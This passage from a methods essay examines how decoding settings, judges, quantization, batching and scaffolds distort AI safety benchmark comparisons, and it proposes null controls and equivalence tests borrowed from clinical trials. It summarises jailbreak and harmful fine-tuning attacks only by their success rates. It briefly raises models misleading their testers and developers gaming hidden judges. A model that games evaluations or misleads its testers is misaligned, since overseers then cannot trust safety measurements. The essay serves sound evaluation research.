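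This search covers the attack's training settings and the chat format, but not decoding. Its results confirm the earlier finding about attacks but add no evidence about temperature. Keeping the best of 40 configurations also inflates the scores somewhat, much as an any-of-K rate counts the worst of K responses. If 40 equally strong attacks had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would on average be about 0.04 too high. Defended and undefended models go through the same search, so most of this inflation should cancel when they are compared.

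The strength of the attack changed the apparent value of a defence far more. In a weakened attack, only 2% of the training data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. With tuned settings, the Booster defence lowered Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every defended version in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster could be valuable against careless fine-tuning and nearly useless against a determined attacker, so its developers have to say which they are measuring.

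The measured benefit of a defence also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a published defence called CRL had the same average score after malicious attacks as the undefended model, 0.85. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller model trained for the task, CRL scored 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, so the defence showed a modest benefit.

Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from each of several models. The base version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, replied to none of the ten harmful requests and mostly continued their text. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it replied to eight. Fraser and colleagues describe the Llama and Mistral models in their Canadian study as instruction-tuned, but the files they link to are the base versions. If they used those files, part of the rise in harmfulness came from models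 learning to answer requests at all, and their figures overstate how much refusal the training removed.

### Why reasoning benchmarks are a poor guide

Capabilities researchers have a similar problem with reported gains. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) is about the reproducibility of progress in reasoning models. In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, lowering the rival model's temperature closed 48% of the gap, which shows that settings can account for a large part of a gain from fine-tuning. There are several reasons not to apply that percentage to safety.

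Mathematics benchmarks can be very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single run by a model that solves about half of them has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. PreSafe's decline from 50.0% to 46.0% on that test is a difference of about one problem. Safety benchmarks usually have hundreds of requests, so chance affects them less. However, their scores depend on a judge, whereas mathematics problems have known answers.

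A correct solution depends on a long chain of steps, and one badly sampled token can spoil any of them. Refusals tend to depend on a few early tokens, so sampling errors don't accumulate in the same way. Lowering the temperature generally helps on problems the model already tends to solve. On harmful requests, it makes the model's most likely response even more likely, including when that response is compliance.

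Length limits can shift mathematics and safety scores in opposite directions. A limit that cuts off a solution before the final answer lowers the mathematics score, so it could hide a gain from fine-tuning. In a safety test, the same limit could create an apparent gain by cutting off responses before the harmful part.

### What share could be due to settings

Fraser and colleagues tested their original and fine-tuned models at two temperatures, but those fine-tunes weren't safety methods. None of the studies tested a safety method and its baseline at two decoding settings with everything else held fixed, so they can't show how much of a published safety gain came from decoding, though they can indicate how large a mismatch would have to be to matter. Xie and colleagues found changes of at most 5 points between greedy decoding and temperature 0.7. The table shows how a shift of that size would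 affect three comparisons from the PreSafe paper, all for the 7B model on StrongREJECT.

| Comparison | Reported difference | Share that a 5-point shift would explain |
|---|---|---|
| PreSafe and the untreated model | 60.6 points | 8% |
| PreSafe and R2D | 10.9 points | 46% |
| PreSafe with and without its extra training signal | 5.8 points | 86% |

These percentages assume a hypothetical mismatch, since the paper lists the same evaluation settings throughout. On these figures, a modest difference in temperature could not produce PreSafe's gain over the untreated model, but it could produce most of the difference between two versions of the method. Chance variation between training runs could also account for a difference of 5.8 points, if the spread between seeds is close to the widest that Fraser and colleagues found. On WildJailbreak, the extra training signal lowered the ASR from 53.6%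 to 18.8%, a drop too large for either cause to explain.

A shift of 5 points may be too small for temperatures above 0.8, where PreSafe's failures on WildJailbreak rose sharply. The sweep did not include the untreated model. Running it at the same temperatures, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, would be enough to estimate the possible artifact in that range.

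## What papers, benchmarks and developers disclose

A reader can check a published safety gain for mismatched decoding settings only if the researchers report those settings. Disclosure varies, even within one organisation. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that the independent body ran every model at a temperature of 0.01. MLCommons's latest benchmark measures how much worse models behave when someone disguises a harmful request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) state that they recorded the decoding settings but give no temperature or length limit.

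The table compares these two benchmarks with four tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Year | Temperature | Top-p | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | 2024 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 500 tokens |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 0 | No effect | 512 tokens |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 0.7 | 1 | 1,024 tokens |
| Larsen's stability study | 2025 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 | Off | 512 tokens |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 and Vicuna | 2026 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2,048 tokens, including the request |
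| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | 2026 | Not printed | Not printed | Not printed |

Ollama's default temperature is 0.8. Someone who tested one model with HarmBench's settings, then SORRY-Bench's, then Ollama's would use three different temperatures without making an unusual choice. Xie and colleagues warn in a footnote to the SORRY-Bench paper that a fixed setting such as their 0.7 may not fully capture how safe a model is.

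Studies of attacks also use different temperatures. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that earlier work generated the tested model's responses at temperature 0 for the PAIR attack, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 1 for LAA. In the paper's own runs, LAA's attack success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The difference between the published rates for LAA and PAIR may therefore be partly due to temperature.

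### From a fixed temperature to a fixed system

A temperature of 0.01 is practically greedy decoding. In the two-token example, a refusal token that leads by only 0.05 logits has odds of about 148 to 1, and a top-p of 0.7 then removes the other token. MLCommons chose the low temperature to make responses less variable, and noted that it could also reduce the risk of unusual and potentially unsafe responses. It listed this choice as a limitation because the 13 models might be less safe at a higher temperature, and it planned to test each system at several temperatures in future.

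Small changes in a model's rate of unsafe responses could change its grade, because MLCommons graded each model against a reference model that was rarely unsafe. On indiscriminate weapons, the reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of 2,290 requests. A model at 0.5% would get a grade of "moderate" risk, and a model at 0.7% would get "moderate-high", a difference of about five responses. A model's overall grade was its worst grade on any hazard. MLCommons warned readers not to treat the v0.5 grades as meaningful signals of safety, but it kept grading models against a reference.

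AILuminate, the benchmark that followed v0.5, grades a "system under test", which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, written for version 1.1, defines as a complete chatbot with all its settings fixed, including the temperature, the system prompt and any guard layers. If a developer changes any of these in a way that affects the workflow, the result counts as a different system. The definition doesn't require two systems to run at the same temperature.

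The definition suits buyers, who will use the whole system as its developer set it up, better than it suits researchers. If a company adds a guard layer, lowers the temperature at the same time and gets a better grade, that grade is correct for the new system but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the guard. The grade also stops applying if a customer raises the temperature again, even though the product's name stays the same.

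Temperature can also affect a system's grade by changing the reference's rate of violating responses. AILuminate grades a system "Good" if its own rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, and "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times. A system with a rate of 2.6% gets "Good" when the reference's rate is 2%, but "Fair" if a lower temperature cuts the reference's rate to 1.5%. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on version 1.0, names temperature as one source of uncertainty in the grades, but its analysis concentrates on the judge's mistakes, which the benchmark's developers considered the largest source.

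### Recorded but not printed

For their jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then in disguised forms. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Each comparison used the same generation settings for plain and disguised requests, so different settings can't explain the increase.

The missing values matter more for one of the stranger results. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. The models may have recognised the disguises or failed to understand them, and Maple and colleagues also list decoding effects as a possible cause. For example, a low length limit could cut off a long role-play answer before its harmful part. Readers can't judge whether this is plausible without knowing the limit.

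The same problem arises when comparing benchmark releases. The average increase was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed. A reader would need both versions' settings to know whether decoding changed too.

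They deliberately withhold the judge's configuration, including its decoding procedures, from everyone except authorised reviewers. Developers who knew the judge's models and prompts could tune their systems to satisfy it without making them safer. That risk is a good reason to hide the judge's prompts but a much weaker reason to hide the tested models' temperature, since knowing it would help developers little in gaming the judge.

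The benchmark's report gives the judge's error rates instead of the configuration. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. But a reader can't use these figures to correct the results. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all harmless responses would report a harmful rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one, and the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. With that rate, the correction formula from the section on judges gives an impossible true harmful rate of about −42%. The responses used to measure the errors were presumably much harder to label than those in the benchmark as a whole.

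Government guidance allows this kind of selective disclosure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to specify the configurations they tested but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the evaluation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* describes international guidance on recording the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. An evaluator can record all of these without publishing them, which leaves the public unable to check a comparison.

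### Greedy tests of systems that sample

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant way to generate responses in research on attacks and defences. Deployed chat systems normally sample, so much of this research measures models under settings that few users encounter. The settings table has too few entries to test whether greedy decoding is dominant, but it suggests that decoding choices vary more among benchmarks than among studies of attacks.

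Beyer and colleagues argue that greedy tests make models look safer than they are, because a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text in a substantial share of sampled responses. The experiments with up to 1,000 responses per request support this for any-of-K rates, which measure how often a persistent user gets at least one harmful response in K tries. They don't support it for users who ask once, because no model's single-response rate was more than a point lower under greedy decoding than under sampling.

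A test with one greedy response can also overstate how well an attack works. A wording that succeeds under greedy decoding may succeed only some of the time on a system that samples, but the test would count it as a complete success.

Greedy decoding is popular because it is convenient, needs only one response per request, and removes deliberate randomness, which gives another team a better chance of reproducing the result. For plain requests, drawing 50 responses takes about 50 times as much compute as drawing one. For an attack that already uses a lot of compute, the relative increase is small. Beyer and colleagues put the search in GCG at 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per request with its default settings. By the same accounting, 50 responses of 500 tokens each would add 25,000 passes, or about 10%, plus the work of judging them.

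Details other than decoding settings can also change a result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways that a careful researcher might choose, varying the chat template, the token-filtering rules and the numerical precision. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85% in the set-ups with a system prompt and was 47% in the one without. Two papers could therefore report the same temperature and length limit and still have ASRs that differ by more than most of the temperature effects measured on single responses.

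Length limits are not standardised either, so a paper that reports a limit of 512 tokens also has to state whether the limit applies to the model's response or to the text the judge reads.

### The case for imperfect tests

Beyer and colleagues also set out the opposing arguments. The first is that small tests let researchers without much computing power try ideas quickly, and are good enough when an effect is large. One team needed only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to a particular model could achieve very high ASRs. In capabilities research, another team selected 100 questions that reliably approximated models' scores on a test of more than 15,000.

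A second argument is that language may be too ambiguous for a fully objective measure of harm, so researchers should keep improving their judges, as they are already doing, rather than wait for a perfect one. Others might prefer to study models' internal workings instead, because a capable model could adjust its answers to mislead its testers, and better decoding settings wouldn't prevent that.

The most general objection is that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements. Researchers have long criticised the standard image-generation metrics for not matching human perception, yet image generators improved rapidly. Beyer and colleagues also cite evidence that improvements to model design often carry over from one dataset to another, which suggests that a biased test can still show which method is better.

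These arguments are convincing for large effects, such as PreSafe's gain of 60 points over the untreated model. They are less convincing when two defences differ by 3 or 4 points, because a modest mismatch in settings could decide which one looks better. The comparison with image generation is also imperfect, because people can see that pictures have improved, whatever the metric, but nobody can tell from a few conversations whether a model's rate of harmful responses has fallen from 2% to 1%.

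The cost arguments against running more tests hardly apply to describing the tests already run. A team with the budget for only one greedy response to each of 50 requests can still report the temperature, the length limit and the number of responses.

### What the settings leave out

Even a complete list of settings doesn't show how researchers calculated an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous, that released code often omitted the calculation, and that different papers used terms such as "Top-1" for different ways of combining several responses. A reader may therefore know that a team sampled at temperature 0.7 but not whether its 30% ASR is a single-response rate or an any-of-K rate.

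Nguyen and colleagues list their settings in unusual detail, down to the number of recent tokens that the repetition penalty covers. But their study began as a thesis, which doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. The paper adds that all the judges worked from the same set of responses, but notes beside the main results that some details of how responses were selected remain unspecified. Several of the attacks produced more than one response per request, so two judges that applied the same standard could still disagree if they received different responses.

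The list also includes a seed of 0. Nguyen and colleagues state that the experiment with 100 responses to each unchanged request kept the other decoding settings from the main benchmark. If the engine had used one fixed seed for all 100 calls, it should have returned nearly the same response every time. Instead, the share of requests with a harmful response rose from 0% to 50% under the language-model judge, so the seed almost certainly varied in practice. This does not make the results less valid, but a value in a settings file may not describe what the engine did.

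### Hosted models

Testers can choose every setting on an open model, but on a hosted model they have only the controls that the provider offers, which may not include temperature. The provider may also add guard layers that testers can't see. *AILuminate* lists this possibility as a limitation of its results, because its developers accessed some systems through companies' APIs.

If only the provider can set or see a model's temperature, researchers can't match temperatures across models, but they can still treat the models alike by following a rule fixed in advance. For example, a team might decide to use each provider's default settings, the same type of interface and the same number of responses per request. If the interface lets users choose the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers), the rule has to cover that too.

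How much such a rule achieves depends on what the team compares. Suppose it puts its own guard layer around a hosted model and sends the same requests with and without it. Both arms use the same hidden temperature, so the difference between them is the guard's effect at the provider's settings. The provider might change something partway through, so the team should alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the other.

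If a study compares two companies' models, their hidden temperatures may differ. The comparison is then between two products as their providers run them. That may be what a customer wants, but it can't show which company's safety training works better. Choosing "high" reasoning effort for both models doesn't remove the problem, because each company decides what "high" means.

Developers can control settings that their customers can't, so the safety rates in a system card (the report a developer publishes about a model) may come from tests that outsiders can't recreate. To compare such a rate with an independent one, readers need to know the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of responses used for each.

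The choice of interface can cause a dispute even when nobody questions the decoding settings. Suppose a nonprofit tests a company's chatbot through the developer interface and reports a high rate of harmful answers. The company objects that some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. It could be right, because a developer interface and a consumer website can be different systems even when they use the same model.

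The nonprofit can check the company's explanation by repeating the test on the website. If the missing safeguards caused most of the harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers should be clearly lower there, and a similar rate would count against the explanation. But a rerun couldn't isolate the effect of temperature, because moving from a developer interface to a website can change the safeguards, the system prompt and the decoding settings at once.

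## Matched studies with a null control

Even when both arms run under the same settings, researchers need to know how much their measurements vary when nothing important has changed. They can find out with a null control, which is a change that should have no effect on safety, tested in the same way as the change under study. The best examples so far come from work on compressed models and serving software, not guard layers or safety fine-tunes, but the problem of telling an effect from an artifact is the same.

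### Kaya's design

Kaya asked whether storing a model's weights at 4 bits changes how often it refuses. Kaya compared the 16-bit originals of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with 4-bit copies, and used 8-bit copies as the null control. An 8-bit copy is a reasonable null because it and the original assign almost exactly the same likelihood to a set of harmless replies.

Each model took two tests. In the forced-start test, it received 562 harmful requests and had to continue from a fixed compliant opening of eight tokens. In the free-start test, it received 400 requests disguised to avoid refusal and wrote the whole reply itself. Every copy of a model answered the same requests once, with greedy decoding and a 128-token limit.

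Kaya wrote down each main test and its decision rule before collecting the data for it. The plan is a series of dated entries in a private repository, not a public registry, so outsiders have to ask to see its history. The paper lists the departures from the plan. For example, Kaya had planned to label 100 extra pairs of replies by hand but didn't.

Because both arms answered the same requests, the analysis could use McNemar's exact test, which uses only the requests whose labels differ. In the free start, 54 requests got a compliant reply only from the original Llama and 13 only from its 4-bit copy. If compression had no effect on the rate, each of these 67 compliant replies would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The difference of 10.3 points has a margin of error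 of about 4 points, and matching that with two separate sets of requests would have required sets about three times as large.

McNemar's test can detect a difference between two rates, but failing to detect one doesn't show that the rates are the same. Kaya therefore also set an equivalence margin of 5 points and called two copies equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin.

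### How much the null control moved

Kaya reran 100 forced-start requests on the original weights of Qwen2.5 and Llama, and every reply matched the first run token for token, so the software added no randomness. The table shows the results with changed weights.

| Model | Identical replies, 8-bit | Labels changed, 8-bit | Change in harmful rate, 8-bit | Labels changed, 4-bit | Change in harmful rate, 4-bit |
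|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

None of the changes in the rate at 8 bits was statistically different from zero. In this test, compressing Llama to 4 bits changed 18.5% of its labels, about the same as the 18.9% that differed between two sampled runs of the original at temperature 0.7. The 8-bit copy changed more than half as many labels as the 4-bit copy. Without the 8-bit control, the 4-bit result might look like serious damage to Llama's safety training.

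The null control is noisy too. If 10% of 562 labels change at random, the rate typically moves by 1.3 points, so 8-bit storage could still have a small real effect. In a second engine, llama.cpp, the 8-bit Llama complied 2.8 points less often than the original, but the difference was no longer significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

A null control also has to run at the same temperature as the main test. *Instability Floors* (2026), a fairness audit of clinical AI agents, measured how often a model changed its decision when given the same case again. The rate was 2.4% at temperature 0 and 10.0% at temperature 1. A team that measured its null at temperature 0 would therefore underestimate the noise in a comparison run at temperature 1.

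### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the forced start, only Qwen2.5 became more harmful at 4 bits, rising from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the judge. The other two models were equivalent to their originals within 5 points. Qwen2.5's increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's blind hand labels, partly because of replies that the length limit had cut off.

The human labels confirm the direction of the shift but give only a rough estimate of its size, with an interval from 6 to 33 points. Kaya labelled every pair in which the judge had found a difference, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had found no harm. Each of those 25 therefore stands for about 16 requests, and changing one of their labels would move the estimate by nearly 3 points.

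For the free start, Kaya first tried 200 development requests and then tested the findings on 400 new ones.

| Model | Change in compliance at 4 bits, development requests | Change in compliance at 4 bits, new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.5 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 points | +3.8 points |

On the new requests, every estimate shrank and one changed sign. A researcher who stopped after the development requests could have reported that compression raises Qwen3's compliance by 10 points (p = 0.0002), but on the new requests the increase was no longer significant after correction. Llama's drop persisted there, while its 8-bit copy changed by only 1.3 points.

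The refusal rate of Llama's 4-bit copy also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the same disguised style, but barely changed on plain harmless requests. The model had therefore become more reluctant to answer disguised requests, not better at recognising harm. Kaya had not registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, if the study had not included harmless requests, the more reluctant model would have looked safer.

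### Random changes of the same size

Any change to a model's weights might disturb its refusals, so Kaya needed to know whether the rounding itself mattered or only the size of the change. Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit ones to get the rounding error, then made six copies of the original model with other errors of the same size, three by shuffling the real error and three with random noise. Kaya also made copies with the real error reversed, halved or doubled.

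| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5, forced start | Llama, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 points | −7.3 to +6.5 points |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Real error halved | +2.7 points | −5.8 points |
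| Real error doubled | +10.7 points | −17.8 points |

Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero on Llama's tendency to refuse, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the push towards refusal. The effect of the real error grew with the error's size and changed direction when Kaya reversed the error. These results are good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding caused both shifts.

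The attribution is firmer for Qwen2.5 than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies alone averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, and six random copies is a small sample when individual copies range over 14 points. That range also makes it risky to rely on one control, because a single random copy could have reproduced most of Llama's shift or shifted in the opposite direction, depending on which one Kaya made.

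With the halved error, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, but the likelihood it assigned to harmless text hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the error. The number of bits doesn't predict the outcome either. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced Qwen2.5's shift but not Llama's, and llama.cpp's common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model.

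These findings apply to three small models under greedy decoding, with one reply per request. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family, and Kaya was the only human labeller and saw the two replies of each pair side by side. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used two people for its blind audit of 300 responses, and they agreed 89% of the time on whether a response was a refusal. The refusal rate on harmful requests was 76.7% by their final labels and 82.0% by the automatic judge's.

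### Batches of requests

Batch size can differ between two arms without anyone choosing it, because a busy server groups requests as they arrive. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under greedy decoding, alone and in batches of up to 32. The set included both safety prompts and capability tests, such as knowledge and reasoning questions. If batching only disturbs all output slightly, labels on responses to both kinds of prompt should change about equally often.

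In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, safety labels initially appeared to change more often than capability labels, in 0.51% of cases compared with 0.14%. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases and found 17 real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, for instance when the model worded the same refusal differently. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate for safety labels to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate, so much of the apparent extra risk to safety may have come from the scorer.

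The rest of the pattern disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The main direction of change also reversed, from harm in the first study (26 of 44 changes) to refusal in the larger one (159 of 240). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The models whose text changed most under batching also had the most changed labels.

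Kadadekar also tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 of the cases whose scores had changed. With vLLM's standard software, 22 labels changed again. With an option that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, no labels or texts changed. Since the model, prompts and hardware were identical, batch-dependent arithmetic is the clear explanation for those cases. In a further experiment, Kadadekar found no overall effect from the other requests in a batch. That result rules out very little, because the experiment could have detected only a change of 4.7 points or more, and the server's records confirmed a shared batch in just 22.1% of cases.

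The safety rate can't move by more than the share of labels that change. Even if all 0.51% had flipped in the same direction, batching would have shifted the safety rate by half a point, and by 2.4 points in the least stable of the 15 models. Mismatched batches therefore can't explain a 5-point safety gain in these models under greedy decoding. Larsen found much higher flip rates at temperature 0, from 5% to 12%, but used five runs per request and counted changes between three labels.

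### Tolerance bands and equivalence tests

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a larger audit, shows what can happen without such checks. It examines whether a compressed model that still writes well can skip safety testing. The audit covered 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Nine versions kept or improved their score on a text-quality measure while their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points, and a tenth version nearly met the same criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled a large sample of the responses, and none of the ten cases changed category.

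The 8-bit versions served as an informal null, since their refusal rates moved by at most 2.6 points. But the arms were less closely matched than in Kaya's study, which compared each llama.cpp copy with a 16-bit original running in llama.cpp. Kadadekar used different software for different formats and had one baseline per model, so part of a large drop could come from the software or from how it formats a chat. With AWQ on Llama-3.2-3B, refusals fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's test, while compliance rose by only 1.0 in Kaya's. The requests, judges and rounded weights also differed, so the software is only one possible reason for the gap.

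Kadadekar's limits of 2 and 5 points for "stable" quality are tolerance bands, and the paper states that it did not run a formal equivalence test for every case. This matters for small changes. For example, if 10% of labels change among 200 requests and refusals fall by 2.6 points, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 1.1. The estimate is within a 5-point band, but the data are compatible with a fall of more than 5 points.

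Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows how to work out the number of paired items that an equivalence test needs. If f is the share of labels that differ between the arms and m is the margin, then

n = 8.56 · f / m²

This gives an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, and any real difference increases the required sample size. Singh's formula uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which gives only about a 60% chance because both ends of the interval have to stay inside the margin.

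| Labels that differ | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 343 | 952 | 2,141 | 8,564 |
| 18.5% | 634 | 1,761 | 3,961 | 15,844 |

The second row uses the share for Kaya's 4-bit Llama. The 562 forced-start requests were slightly too few to test a margin of 5 points, although Llama passed that test anyway. A margin of 3 points would have needed more than three times as many requests. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none came with a margin declared in advance.

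*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026), a third paper, includes formal tests. In speculative decoding, a smaller model proposes tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up generation. Under greedy decoding this should leave the output unchanged apart from rounding, so the study resembles a null control. In one part, 267 of 2,859 paired responses differed in wording, but only ten of those differences changed a safety label. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, both arms scored 100%, and the usual formula for the confidence interval doesn't work in that case.

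One set of those verdicts is doubtful. When Kadadekar switched between two 16-bit number formats, only 36% to 53% of the responses stayed identical, and the paper reports that all nine safety measures remained equivalent. One of the nine had risen by 2.7 points. For that measure to pass with a 3-point margin, its interval could extend no more than 0.3 points above the estimate. That would take about 7,900 paired responses even if every changed label had moved in the same direction, and the entire run for that pair of models had 4,006. The rates did stay fairly close, but a run of that size can't establish equivalence for a change so near the margin.

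### A registered trial of larger models

Matched studies can be publicly registered and run on current commercial models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with and without scaffolds, which are software that adds steps around a model, such as a second round of criticism. Gringras registered the plan publicly, removed signs of the scaffold from the text before a judge saw it, set an equivalence margin of 2 points, and included factual questions with no safety content as a control.

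Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 responses in the study, that drop was statistically significant and within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter by the study's standard. The third scaffold lowered the average by 7.3 points, but the scores of some models changed much more on individual tests. On one test of whether a model flatters its user's opinions, that scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

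Because the study kept full records, Gringras found that an older Gemini model had produced 2,000 of the responses, and excluded them. Without a record of which model had answered, an accidental change of model could have been mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. Even in this study, decoding was not fully matched. The plan allowed 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for scaffolded ones, and GPT-5.2 offered no control over temperature.

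### Applying the designs to guards and fine-tunes

Suppose the team in the opening example had copied everything from Kaya except the equal settings. It sends the same 100 requests to both arms, and people label the responses blind. The unprotected model refuses 88 at temperature 1, and the protected model refuses all 100 under greedy decoding. All 12 changed labels switch to refusal, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0005. The test correctly rules out chance, but it can't separate the effect of the protection from the effect of temperature.

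A null control would help only if it shared the protected arm's settings. An 8-bit copy of the unprotected model at temperature 1 would again refuse about 88 of the 100 requests, which would wrongly reassure the team that the gain was real. If the team ran the protected arm's software with the guard's blocking switched off, the model would refuse all 100, and the apparent gain would disappear.

The equivalent of Kaya's random errors for a guard is to block the same number of requests at random. In the earlier example, where a guard flags 60 of 100 harmful requests, blocking 60 of them at random would stop about 12 of the 20 harmful responses. Only what the guard stops beyond that can come from recognising which requests would produce harm. If the team also matched the number of harmless requests blocked, the comparison would separate the effect of choosing the right requests from the effect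 of blocking many.

Studies of fine-tunes also need to repeat the training. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two sets of training labels using the same five training seeds for each. Refusals of harmless requests averaged 40.5% with one set and 45.6% with the other, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.4 points, so the choice of seed can't explain the gap. Kaya's design has no such step because compressing a model with a fixed recipe always gives the same copy. If applied to a single fine-tune, the design would measure that model accurately but wouldn't show whether the training recipe would work again.

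Training on ordinary data can weaken refusals by itself, so it wouldn't serve as a null control for a safety fine-tune. It could still separate the effect of the safety examples from the effect of further training in general.

Even a perfectly matched comparison, with greedy decoding in both arms, would have missed the effect of temperature on the Llama models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. It also would not measure the worst of many sampled responses.

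## A parity protocol built from clinical-trial methods

A drug trial can mislead in the same way as a safety comparison with mismatched decoding settings. If researchers give the new drug at its best dose and the older drug at a dose that causes needless side effects, the new drug can look better even if it isn't. Medical researchers have studied this problem and written rules to prevent it, and most of those rules also apply to language models.

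### The comparator's dose

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. The researchers masked the drug names and doses in 30 abstracts from company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, the abstract favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company funded the trial.

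Unequal doses were one possible reason. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses brought more side effects without more benefit. Trials funded by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, some allowing up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

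Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove the doses changed any result, and that testing this would require repeating a trial without the suspected bias. Later evidence on sponsorship is mixed. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (2008), a systematic review, found that differences between the drugs favoured the funder's product in five of six industry-funded cases. But *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* (2024) found no average advantage for sponsored drugs in the share of patients who stopped treatment for any reason. Unfair doses can clearly bias a trial, but it is much harder to show how often this has happened.

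*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats the choice of dose as a question of fairness. It tells researchers to consider whether one drug seemed less effective because its dose was too low, or less tolerable because its dose was too high. A convincing comparison may need several doses of both drugs. For language models, this means testing both arms at more than one temperature.

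In the survival example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the groups differ in length of follow-up rather than dose, with three years for one group and two for the other. In their version with equal follow-up, 65% of patients survive three years on the new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Even then, calling the new treatment superior means extending the result from the patients in the trial to patients in general, and from survival to everything else that matters, such as side effects and cost. The most obvious side effect of a safety intervention is that the model refuses harmless requests.

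### Defining the estimand

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes rules for drug trials in many countries, asks researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before they design the trial. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) divides that definition into parts, and each part has a counterpart in a comparison of AI safety interventions.

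| Part of the estimand | Drug trial | Safety comparison |
|---|---|---|
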